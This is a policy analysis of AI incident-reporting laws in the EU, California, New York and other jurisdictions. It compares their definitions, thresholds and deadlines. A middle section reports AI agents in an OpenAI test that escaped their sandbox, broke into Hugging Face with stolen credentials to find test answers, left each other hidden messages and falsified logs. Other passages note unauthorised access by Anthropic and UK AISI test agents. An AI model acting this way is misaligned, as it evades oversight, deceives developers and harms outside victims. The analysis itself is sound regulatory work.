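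Nine of the 27 provisions place the duty on the provider. Three of these are binding and in force, all of them EU law. The other six are two pieces of EU guidance, a British evaluation template, Australian guidance and two clauses in a Brazilian bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years. So the sample contains no binding provision in force outside the EU that requires providers to report serious AI incidents. This finding does not extend to the United States, where SB 53 had been in force for seven months by then.

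Elsewhere, the duty to report falls on organizations other than the model's developer. Israel's provisions apply to organizations that use AI and to regulated financial bodies. In Japan and Brazil, public bodies report to other public bodies, which creates a record but no accountability outside government. Six more provisions only promise a reporting system or authorize one, and none of those systems is operating yet.

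Under every reporting duty in the sample, including the EU's, a single organization must report on what is within its own control. No rule makes any authority responsible for combining reports of the same failure from several developers.

### Borrowed and purpose-built channels

The EU created a new channel for all five of its provisions on AI incident reporting. Eight provisions in other jurisdictions use existing channels for financial crime, cyber incidents, data and health breaches, or online safety. Seven of those eight are in guidance that is not legally binding.

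South Korea has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Apart from the EU, it is the only jurisdiction in the sample with binding obligations on providers of general-purpose AI. According to the journalist Kim (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, the strictest safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. The companies behind these systems must assess and reduce risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

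The Act and its enforcement decree create no channel for reporting individual incidents. The only Korean reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found is in guidelines for the financial sector. Under it, financial companies should tell their supervisor when an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has happened or may happen, using the existing reporting system for other financial incidents. The provision does not cover hospitals or the developer of the AI model.

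The Korean guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalty, but they probably have more force than this suggests. Schwab and colleagues point out that a financial regulator already supervises the firms it writes to and can raise the matter at its next contact with them.

When the researchers closed their dataset, the Korean government was consulting on a draft notification for operators of the largest models, which might have added a reporting duty. In mid-November Kim still described the Act's duties as monitoring, responding and submitting results, with no separate report for each incident, so there was probably still no such duty. The law may also change in other ways, since a working group began turning proposed amendments into statutory text in September (Lee, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*).

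India has five reporting provisions, as many as the EU, but none of India's applies to the company that built the model. Some are based on cybersecurity rules. CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, already required reports of cyber incidents, and its guidelines now list AI-assisted exploitation as a reportable event. The 2026 rules for online intermediaries are based on platform law. They require a platform to report material involving an offence if another statute makes reporting that offence compulsory. A platform that doesn't report it loses its legal protection against liability for what users post. This was the only binding reporting duty in force outside the EU that applied to private companies.

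Borrowing an existing channel is quick, and its regulator already has powers over the firms concerned and staff who know how to handle reports. But the channel usually keeps the older system's trigger for reporting. An AI failure that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not require a report to anyone, however much harm it does. If the criminals in the fictional case also attacked a hospital in Delhi, the hospital would report a cyberattack to CERT-In, which would learn that a model was involved only if the hospital had found out.

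Israel has adapted the trigger for reports in an existing system to cover AI. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other reporting bodies to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes, including in a customer's conduct. The reports go through the existing channel, but officials can pick out the ones that involve AI. This approach would be much less work for most countries than writing a new law, but it only works for harms that the older system was already meant to catch.

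California and New York mix the two approaches. Both created new reporting duties with their own triggers, but California sends the reports to an existing emergency agency and New York sends them to an existing financial regulator.

In November 2026 the Australian government announced new legislation that would require frontier AI companies to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents, and would create a dedicated regulator. According to Kim, the government was partly motivated by an event in September, when OpenAI told it that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government thought it had received too little information about the break-in. It has not yet decided which companies the law would cover or when it would start.

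## What counts as a reportable AI incident

A company has to report only the events that fit a law's definition, and the definitions in the EU and California differ more than their similar names suggest. The EU defines a "serious incident" mainly by the harm, so a single death can be enough. California defines a "critical safety incident" first by what went wrong with the model, and in most cases someone must also have died or been injured. An event can therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California.

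### The definitions side by side

The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm of any size. The OECD also defines a "serious AI incident". Neither definition is legally binding, but Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act contains a legal definition that closely resembles the OECD's definition of a serious incident.

| Type of harm | OECD, "serious AI incident" | EU AI Act, "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|
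| Health | Death or serious harm to health | The same |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | The same |
| Rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU-law obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights" |
| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

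The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident instead.

| Clause | Event | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Somebody accesses, modifies or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materializes | Harm results |
| Loss of control | The developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
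| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | The behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it |

New York adopted the same definition in the final RAISE Act. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an earlier version set the threshold at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

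People often misquote SB 53 because it defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in the table determines what a developer must report. The second, in the Labor Code's whistleblower protections, has a theft clause that also covers damage to property. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes the whistleblower version when discussing reporting, which makes the duty look wider than it is. Under the reporting definition, the theft clause does not require a report if thieves use a stolen model to wipe a company's servers and nobody gets hurt.

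### Harm that nearly happened

The OECD and EU definitions both require that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The OECD separately classifies an event that could have led to harm as an "AI hazard". California's deception clause is the only part of its definition that applies before anybody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses.

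The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes slightly further than the Act, because its signatories also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including theft of the weights. They still do not have to report a near miss on its own. When they report a serious incident, they should include any related patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses, so the AI Office would usually learn of near misses only after something worse had happened.

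### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's best-known number applies to only part of the law. It comes from the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. Intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

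- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The most natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has materialized only once the harm passes one of those two thresholds. The wording could also support a wider reading, under which a smaller harm counts if it came from a danger that could have killed more than 50 people.

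The theft and loss-of-control clauses have no such threshold. One bodily injury is enough, even a minor one. Oddly, this means a developer has to report it if a burglar copies a model's weights and uses the model to break one person's wrist, but probably does not have to report it if a customer uses the same model to make a chemical weapon that kills 40 people.

European law sets no numerical thresholds for incidents, so companies need to know what "serious" means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the term for high-risk systems. Serious harm to health includes a hospital admission, a longer hospital stay or the temporary impairment of a bodily function, which is a fairly low bar. The guidance explicitly excludes general-purpose models, so frontier developers can use it only as an analogy.

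The threshold for critical infrastructure is much higher because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of patient records that cannot be reliably restored and the destruction of specialized equipment that is hard to replace. A week-long computer outage at a hospital would not meet this test if the hospital then recovered everything from backups.

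The Commission also narrows the clause on fundamental rights. The clause does not include the word "serious", so it could cover any breach of a law that protects those rights. The Commission wants reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. It says this filter keeps authorities from receiving reports that need no action.

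Even with this guidance, companies must make difficult judgements. Damage to property, for instance, should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but the Commission says the cost of repair is not decisive. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague.

### The link to AI, and misuse

Under the Commission's draft, an AI system has caused a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident or malfunction. An indirect link is enough, such as when software misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on that reading chooses the wrong treatment, harming the patient.

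California requires a tighter link between the model and the harm, since its catastrophe clause covers only harm to which the model "materially contribute[s]." The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer whose chatbot explained how to make a poison could therefore argue that a chemistry textbook contains similar instructions.

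The definitions differ most on misuse. The OECD's covers the "use" of an AI system as well as its malfunction, which includes criminal use. The EU text covers an "incident or malfunctioning", and the Commission's draft is unclear about whether that includes misuse. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which hardly fits a model that does exactly what a criminal asks. But it also extends causation to "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and excludes only wrong and unexpected use.

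SB 53 covers some misuse but leaves out much of it. Help with a weapon of mass destruction counts towards the catastrophe clause, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a gang uses a model to plan a cyberattack and write the code but directs each step itself, the attack falls outside the definition, regardless of how many people it kills.

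### Who would hear about the hospital attack

The fictional hospital attack shows how much these details matter. In version A, the criminals are paying customers of the developer. In version B, they run a stolen copy of the model.

| Receiving authority | Version A: customers | Version B: stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Probably, because a patient died | Yes, because a patient died; if the developer signed the Code, the theft is also reportable |
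| California and New York | No | Yes, once the developer knows that the theft led to the death |

In version A, the EU's definition covers the death if the AI Office accepts that misuse counts, which it probably would. Offensive cyber capability is one of the four main risks in the Code of Practice, so a developer could hardly call a cyberattack unforeseeable. On the Commission's reading of "serious harm", the developer might have to report even if nobody had died. If the shutdown kept even one patient in hospital longer, that would be enough. The shutdown itself would count only if it were irreversible.

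In California and New York, version A meets none of the four clauses. Nobody stole the weights, and the developer neither lost control of the model nor was deceived by it. The catastrophe clause does not apply because people directed the attack, and even if they had left the model to run it alone, one death is far below the threshold. New York would therefore receive no report from the developer, even though criminals used its model to shut down a hospital there.

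In version B, the theft clause applies because the copied weights led to a death. The statute does not require the victim to be in California, so a death in Germany counts. But until the developer learns of a death or an injury, it has no duty to tell either state about the theft. Other hospitals, and anyone else who could use an early warning, might hear nothing from the states during the most dangerous days.

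The German hospital would also report the attack to its own national authority under the EU's cybersecurity rules, perhaps without any mention of AI.

### When AI agents broke out of their tests

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models ran in an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages from public sources. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access.

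The models then reasoned that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test. They used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into its systems. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

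METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research later investigated the event with OpenAI's permission. Their findings, as reported by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, make it look less like a single accident. AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, had left each other hidden messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. OpenAI also asked the investigators not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

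Two other companies have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said a recent model had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Meta disclosed that its AI had gained access to another organization's systems. In all three companies' cases, the public learned of the events mainly because the company or the victim chose to speak.

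### Why California received no report

At a state legislature hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the four clauses plainly do not apply. Nobody took the weights. OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured. No one has reported damage to Hugging Face anywhere near $1 billion.

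The deception clause is harder to dismiss, because agents that falsify their own logs are deceiving the developer that relies on them. KQED and Mission Local both attribute the gap partly to the models being in an evaluation. But the statute's exception for evaluations appears only in the deception clause and covers only those designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The state would do better to rely on the requirement that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Reasonable officials could disagree about whether 700 agents attacking another company to cheat on a test meet that requirement.

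The state may still learn something about such events because SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But these summaries need not describe any particular incident.

SB 53's defenders argue that it does what its drafters intended. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state never meant the law to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Governor Newsom's office replied to critics that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats change. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, though he regards the work as unfinished.

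Wiener also told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the OpenAI incident. Before SB 53 passed, lawmakers weakened it on this point by cutting back a provision on reporting hacking incidents, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, made a sharper criticism at the August hearing. She said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's danger thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If the thresholds are so high that an ordinary year produces no reports, the state cannot tell whether a company that files no report had nothing to report or ignored the law.

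OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger law too. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August the company proposed that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards". The November recommendations to Newsom also support strengthening the law.

### Whether the EU rules reach a model in testing

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, and both companies told EU officials about their cases, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The AI Office later sent them formal requests for information because it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. These events do not establish whether the companies had a legal duty to report.

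The argument against a duty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), concludes that the duty to report serious incidents may not apply to a model still in testing. A laboratory's most capable models, which are the most likely to break out, could then be exempt during the months when only the laboratory is watching them.

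The argument is weaker in the OpenAI case, because at least one of the models seems to have been on the market already. KQED describes only the more capable model as pre-release. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, because a company would have a much better case for not reporting a breakout that involved only unreleased models.

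Even for a released model, it can be unclear whether the harm is severe enough to report. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and disabled no critical infrastructure, so a company would have to argue about whether it did serious harm to property. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that may fit these cases better than anything in the Act.

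### Ten incidents against eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tried a more systematic test. They built their own set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, based on the EU AI Act, SB 53 and rules in other fields, and then worked through ten incidents. The criteria form a sequence:

1. Did AI play a causal role? If not, discard the incident.
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use? If so, discard it.
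3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did somebody take its weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anybody has suffered harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, judge them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
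7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident can have one of three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for international coordination, "alert" calls for sharing information or offering help, and "discard" calls for no international response.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
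| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospitalizations and deaths | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison; the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
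| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence spread fake news written with AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, like the espionage campaign, but struggled with harm that builds up slowly. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm escalated because criterion 4 allowed many small events to be judged together. But they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm on their scale. These findings are hard to reconcile, and they suggest that the escalations depended partly on judgement where the criteria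 were supposed to decide.

The test has other limits, some of which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. It covered only ten incidents, which other assessors might have classified differently, and there was no independent list of correct answers. Most importantly, they ran the incidents through their own framework, so the results do not measure how many incidents the EU or California would miss. Their criticism of the laws comes from comparing the legal texts with the difficulties they met during the test.

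A developer may see that its model helped someone with a biological weapon but never learn what that person did next. If the law requires reports only after someone dies, the only company with early evidence has no duty to report it. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organization can see both the danger and its result. Health authorities already have a similar rule for a few dangerous diseases.

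This is their strongest point, and version B of the hospital case supports it. The developer learns that somebody has copied the weights and does not learn that anyone has died until two days later. California's law requires nothing of it during those two days.

Judging each event alone can understate the harm. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might rate as a moderate harm, while all of them together rate as severe. California's catastrophe clause requires a "single incident". The EU's financial rules include a rule for adding up events with a common cause, but neither California's clause nor the EU definition does.

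Before a company can report an infringement of fundamental rights, it must know which obligations apply, what breaches them and which of its data would reveal a breach. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are easy to apply but exclude a wide range of harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but meets neither threshold.

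**Continuing harm with no start date.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such harm has no start or end date. Counting it as an incident would put the company permanently over the reporting threshold, but excluding it would mean the authorities never hear of it. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies track the rate of such harms and report an abnormal rise. Banks treat fraud this way because some fraud is always happening, so they look for sudden increases.

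The OpenAI figure is limited evidence of harm. Many of those 500,000 people would have had such symptoms without a chatbot, and the figure does not show how many became worse because of one. A sharp rise in the rate after a new model comes out would be much more informative than the total, which is a good reason to prefer the proposal to a fixed threshold.

### How wide the definition should be

The best argument for a wider definition is that it would give early warning. If OpenAI had told an authority about the irregular activity it saw in May, officials could have urged other laboratories to check their test environments before July. The July attack shows that an event can matter a great deal to other companies even if it injures nobody.

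The best argument against broad reporting requirements is that they would produce too many reports. The Commission narrowed the clause on fundamental rights for this reason, and European banks already complain that they must report trivial events. The problem could be worse for AI, because models in testing often try things their developers did not intend. If a law required developers to report every attempt to leave a test environment, they might file thousands of reports about attempts that failed at the first barrier.

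The burden of reviewing reports depends on how many companies must file them. If ten frontier developers each filed 100 reports a year, the total would be 1,000, less than a third of what EU financial firms reported in 2025. A well-staffed authority could read them all, though New York's new, barely staffed office might not. The EU's Article 73 will eventually cover far more companies, including small ones that build hiring or credit software, so the case for filtering reports is much stronger there.

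Lowering the threshold for every kind of harm is therefore probably the wrong remedy for frontier developers. A short list of events that are reportable even if nobody has yet been harmed would do more. Three obvious candidates are the theft of a model's weights, a model breaking into someone else's computer systems, and a model giving substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction. A developer can recognize the first two from its own records or the victim's complaint, without knowing who was eventually hurt. Help with a weapon is harder to judge and would need some agreement on what counts as substantial.

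Such a list would have covered the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. California would also have learned of the theft in version B when the developer discovered it. Version A would still go unreported there, because the list does not include a customer's misuse of a model for an ordinary cyberattack. Adding all such misuse could bring in reports of many small frauds and break-ins, so a state that wanted reports of cases like version A would do better to add any death or serious injury to which a model materially contributed, including through misuse.

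None of this would help with slow, widespread harm, which needs regular statistics more than incident reports. For that, companies have to count the same thing. OpenAI tracks signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measured the potential for "disempowerment" in a study of 1.5 million conversations. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues point out that the two companies' categories overlap but don't match. Until authorities agree on common categories, each developer will choose its own baseline, and nobody will be able to tell whether one company's users are worse off than another's.

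## Deadlines and what starts the clock

If an AI incident meets a legal definition, the due date for the company's report depends on the length of the reporting window and on the trigger, the moment the window opens. The AI laws in the EU and the American states allow between 24 hours and 15 days for a first report, and they word the triggers for their main deadlines differently.

### Three ways to start the clock

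In its work on cyber incidents at banks, the FSB sorted triggers into three types. An occurrence trigger starts the clock when the incident happens, even if nobody has noticed. A detection trigger starts it when the company becomes aware of the incident. A threshold trigger starts it when the company judges that the effects have reached the level set in the rule.

The choice matters a great deal in version B of the fictional case, where criminals use a stolen copy of a model's weights to shut down hospital systems on a Monday. The developer's monitoring detects a sign of the theft on Wednesday, and on Friday the developer learns that a patient has died. Suppose a rule allows 72 hours for reporting and sets its threshold at one death.

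| Trigger | Clock starts (UTC) | Report due (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Monday 1 March, 09:00 | Thursday 4 March, 09:00 |
| Detection | Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | Saturday 6 March, 09:00 |
| Threshold | Friday 5 March, 09:00 | Monday 8 March, 09:00 |

With an occurrence trigger, the clock starts when the incident happens, so the report can be due in the same hour that the developer confirms its model played a role. A company that detects the incident later may miss the deadline before it knows there is anything to report. The FSB thinks this risk could encourage companies to invest in detection.

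A detection trigger is fairer to a company that attackers have deceived, but the company may know very little when the report falls due. It also favours companies with poor monitoring, whose clock never starts for the incidents they miss. A threshold trigger suits incidents that become serious over weeks, but it requires companies to interpret the threshold in the same way.

In one variant, which uses a materiality filter, the clock starts at occurrence or detection, but only significant incidents need a report. A company that reaches the deadline without knowing whether its incident is significant has to guess. The other variant, a "likely to breach" clause, makes companies report incidents that they expect to cross the threshold. The European Central Bank, for example, gives banks two hours from when an incident exceeds its thresholds or from when the bank can reasonably assume that it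 will, whichever is earlier. The authority finds out sooner, but the bank has to forecast how the incident will develop.

### What different windows invite

The wording of the reporting window also affects when companies report. A start-bound window sets only when reporting should begin, with a word such as "immediately". An end-bound window sets only a deadline, such as "within 6 hours". A defined window sets both, as in "without delay, but no later than 24 hours".

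The FSB warns that a company with a start-bound window may delay its report to understand the incident better. If the rule sets a specific limit, most reports may arrive close to it. The FSB has no figures on when banks file, but the prediction is plausible because companies seldom benefit from reporting early.

In the FSB's 2022 survey, very few financial authorities used occurrence triggers, and the rest were evenly split between detection and threshold triggers. Deadlines for first reports ranged from immediately to 72 hours, and most were within 24 hours. Windows that opened at a threshold were slightly shorter than those that opened at detection. The FSB suggests this is because a bank that has already judged an incident serious has done part of the analysis and needs less time to report it. This implies, sensibly, that a rule with a later trigger should have a shorter window, but California's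 AI law does the opposite.

### The time limits in AI laws

| Rule | Time allowed for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | The provider "becomes aware of the serious incident" |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
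| California, SB 53 | 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A "determination" that an incident has occurred, or facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that it has |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Facts that establish a "reasonable belief" |
| All three states, if lives are in danger | 24 hours | The developer "discovers" that the incident could very soon kill or badly hurt someone |

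Article 73 covers high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the rule as it stood in July 2026, the provider must report "immediately" once it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. If somebody has died, it is enough to suspect that the system was the cause. The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days are maximums, so a provider that finds the cause on the third day should report that day, even if it has twelve days left.

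The text is less clear about whose knowledge starts the clock. The outer limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as a hospital. The most natural reading is that the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer has to file the report. On a stricter reading, the deployer's knowledge could also start the provider's clock, and the provider could lose several days if the deployer was slow to notify it.

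Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes until it has told the authorities. A company that wants to fix a dangerous fault quickly therefore has a reason to report it before the deadline. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The three American states must review the reports they receive, but their laws set no deadline for the review.

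The European Commission's draft guidance lists early warning as the first purpose of Article 73. The article's fifteen-day deadline is much longer than the one day most financial authorities allow. The guidance says the warning should help authorities spot harmful patterns and important risks. Fifteen days may be soon enough to find a pattern, but it is too slow to help the next victim of an ongoing attack.

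For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires reports only "without undue delay", which is a start-bound window. The Code of Practice sets the time limits, which METR lists in its summary of frontier AI laws, updated in July 2026. Article 73 has no equivalent to the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, which include theft of model weights.

The 15-day period in the Code runs from when the developer "becomes aware of the model's involvement", according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). This wording is helpful because a developer might read about a hospital attack in the news days before it has reason to connect the attack with its model. For deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough, the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

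California's wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws. The 15-day window works more like one that starts when harm crosses a threshold than one that starts when a developer detects a problem. Under most of the law's clauses, an event becomes a critical safety incident only when someone dies or is injured, so a developer cannot discover one until it knows about the harm. The developer then has 360 hours to report, five times the longest window in the FSB's survey.

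India and China have much shorter limits, but for cybersecurity incidents rather than AI failures as such. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, gives organizations six hours from when they notice an incident. India's central bank gives the firms it regulates at most six hours too. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report when an incident occurs, which the FSB recorded as an immediate deadline triggered by the incident's occurrence. Under measures that took effect in November 2025, most operators have four hours to report incidents above the lowest grade, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. If somebody broke into an AI company and copied its model weights, the company would have hours to report it in China and five days under the EU's Code.

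### When 72 hours is longer than 15 days

New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but because of what starts the clock, New York reports could have come due later. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her memo described a duty to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company could have postponed that deadline by taking a long time to decide whether an incident had occurred.

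The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), adds a second trigger, "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If a developer learns such facts on 1 June, the clock starts that day, even if its lawyers don't conclude until 21 June that they amount to a critical safety incident.

| Rule | If the clock starts with the facts | If it starts with the lawyers' conclusion |
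|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 4 June | 24 June |
| 15 days | 16 June | 6 July |

Under the governor's wording, New York's report would have been due on 24 June. California's could be due on 16 June, if "discovering" an incident means learning the facts. In that case, New York's 72-hour rule would have produced a later report than California's 15-day rule. With the added trigger, New York's report is due on 4 June.

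New York's text is still flawed because it joins the two triggers with "or" without saying which one prevails. If the developer could choose, it would always pick the determination, which comes later, and the reasonable-belief trigger would have no effect. A court would therefore probably apply whichever trigger comes first. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone and is the better model for other states.

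Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the reasonable-belief standard can require a developer to act before anyone has confirmed the harm. The standard also depends on facts that an investigator can later check in the developer's records, whereas it is much harder to prove when a company made up its mind.

### Incidents that nobody notices

None of the deadlines in the AI laws puts much pressure on companies to find incidents, and a developer can be slow to discover its own. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped them days before OpenAI connected the attack to the test.

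The break-in injured nobody and California received no report, but the case shows how the three triggers differ. Under a 72-hour rule with an occurrence trigger, the deadline could have passed before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Under a detection trigger, the company would have been on time however long it took to make the connection, provided it reported promptly afterwards. A threshold trigger based on deaths or injuries would never have started the clock.

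When an authority hears of an incident late, it needs to know whether the company was slow to detect the incident or slow to report it, because slow detection calls for better monitoring, while a deadline can deal with slow reporting. To tell which happened, the authority needs both the date of the incident and the date the company discovered it. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require a report form to include a field for the first date but not the second. Unless the states add the second, an official who receives a report on 20 March about an event on 1 March will not know whether the company reported late.

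In July 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published accounts similar to OpenAI's of tests that affected real systems. The institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

Better monitoring would help, but people rather than monitoring systems reported 38.3% of the incidents in Yan and colleagues' study of generative-AI cloud services. The share may well be higher for misuse, because the damage occurs on other people's computers. Sidhu and colleagues write that developers may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those whose effects are spread over many people, and must rely on reports from the people affected. How soon a developer becomes aware of an incident may therefore depend on whether a victim can reach someone at the company who understands the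 problem.

Automated monitoring also makes it harder to say when a company became aware. Developers screen some conversations as they happen, analyse the suspicious ones more slowly afterwards, and periodically review stored logs. Employees then sort real incidents from false alarms. If a monitor raises an alert on Wednesday and nobody opens it until Monday, the developer could argue that its clock started on Monday. The reporting clauses in Article 73 and the three state laws do not settle this. Authorities could do so in guidance, for example by treating a company as aware a fixed number of hours after a serious alert.

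### First reports and later ones

Phased reporting makes a short deadline easier to meet because the first report can be incomplete. The FSB would limit that report to minimal information and leave the technical details, full effects and recovery work to later updates.

Some authorities want an update at fixed intervals, such as every 24 hours, some want one whenever the situation changes, and others want one only after the company has resolved the incident. The final report may be due a fixed time after resolution, such as 30 days, or whenever the company finishes its review.

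These later dates are easier to align than the first deadline because authorities' mandates matter less once the emergency is over. By then, the authorities mainly want to know what went wrong, and the company carries out only one investigation to find out. If two authorities asked for a final report 30 days after the incident ended, the company could send them the same document on the same day.

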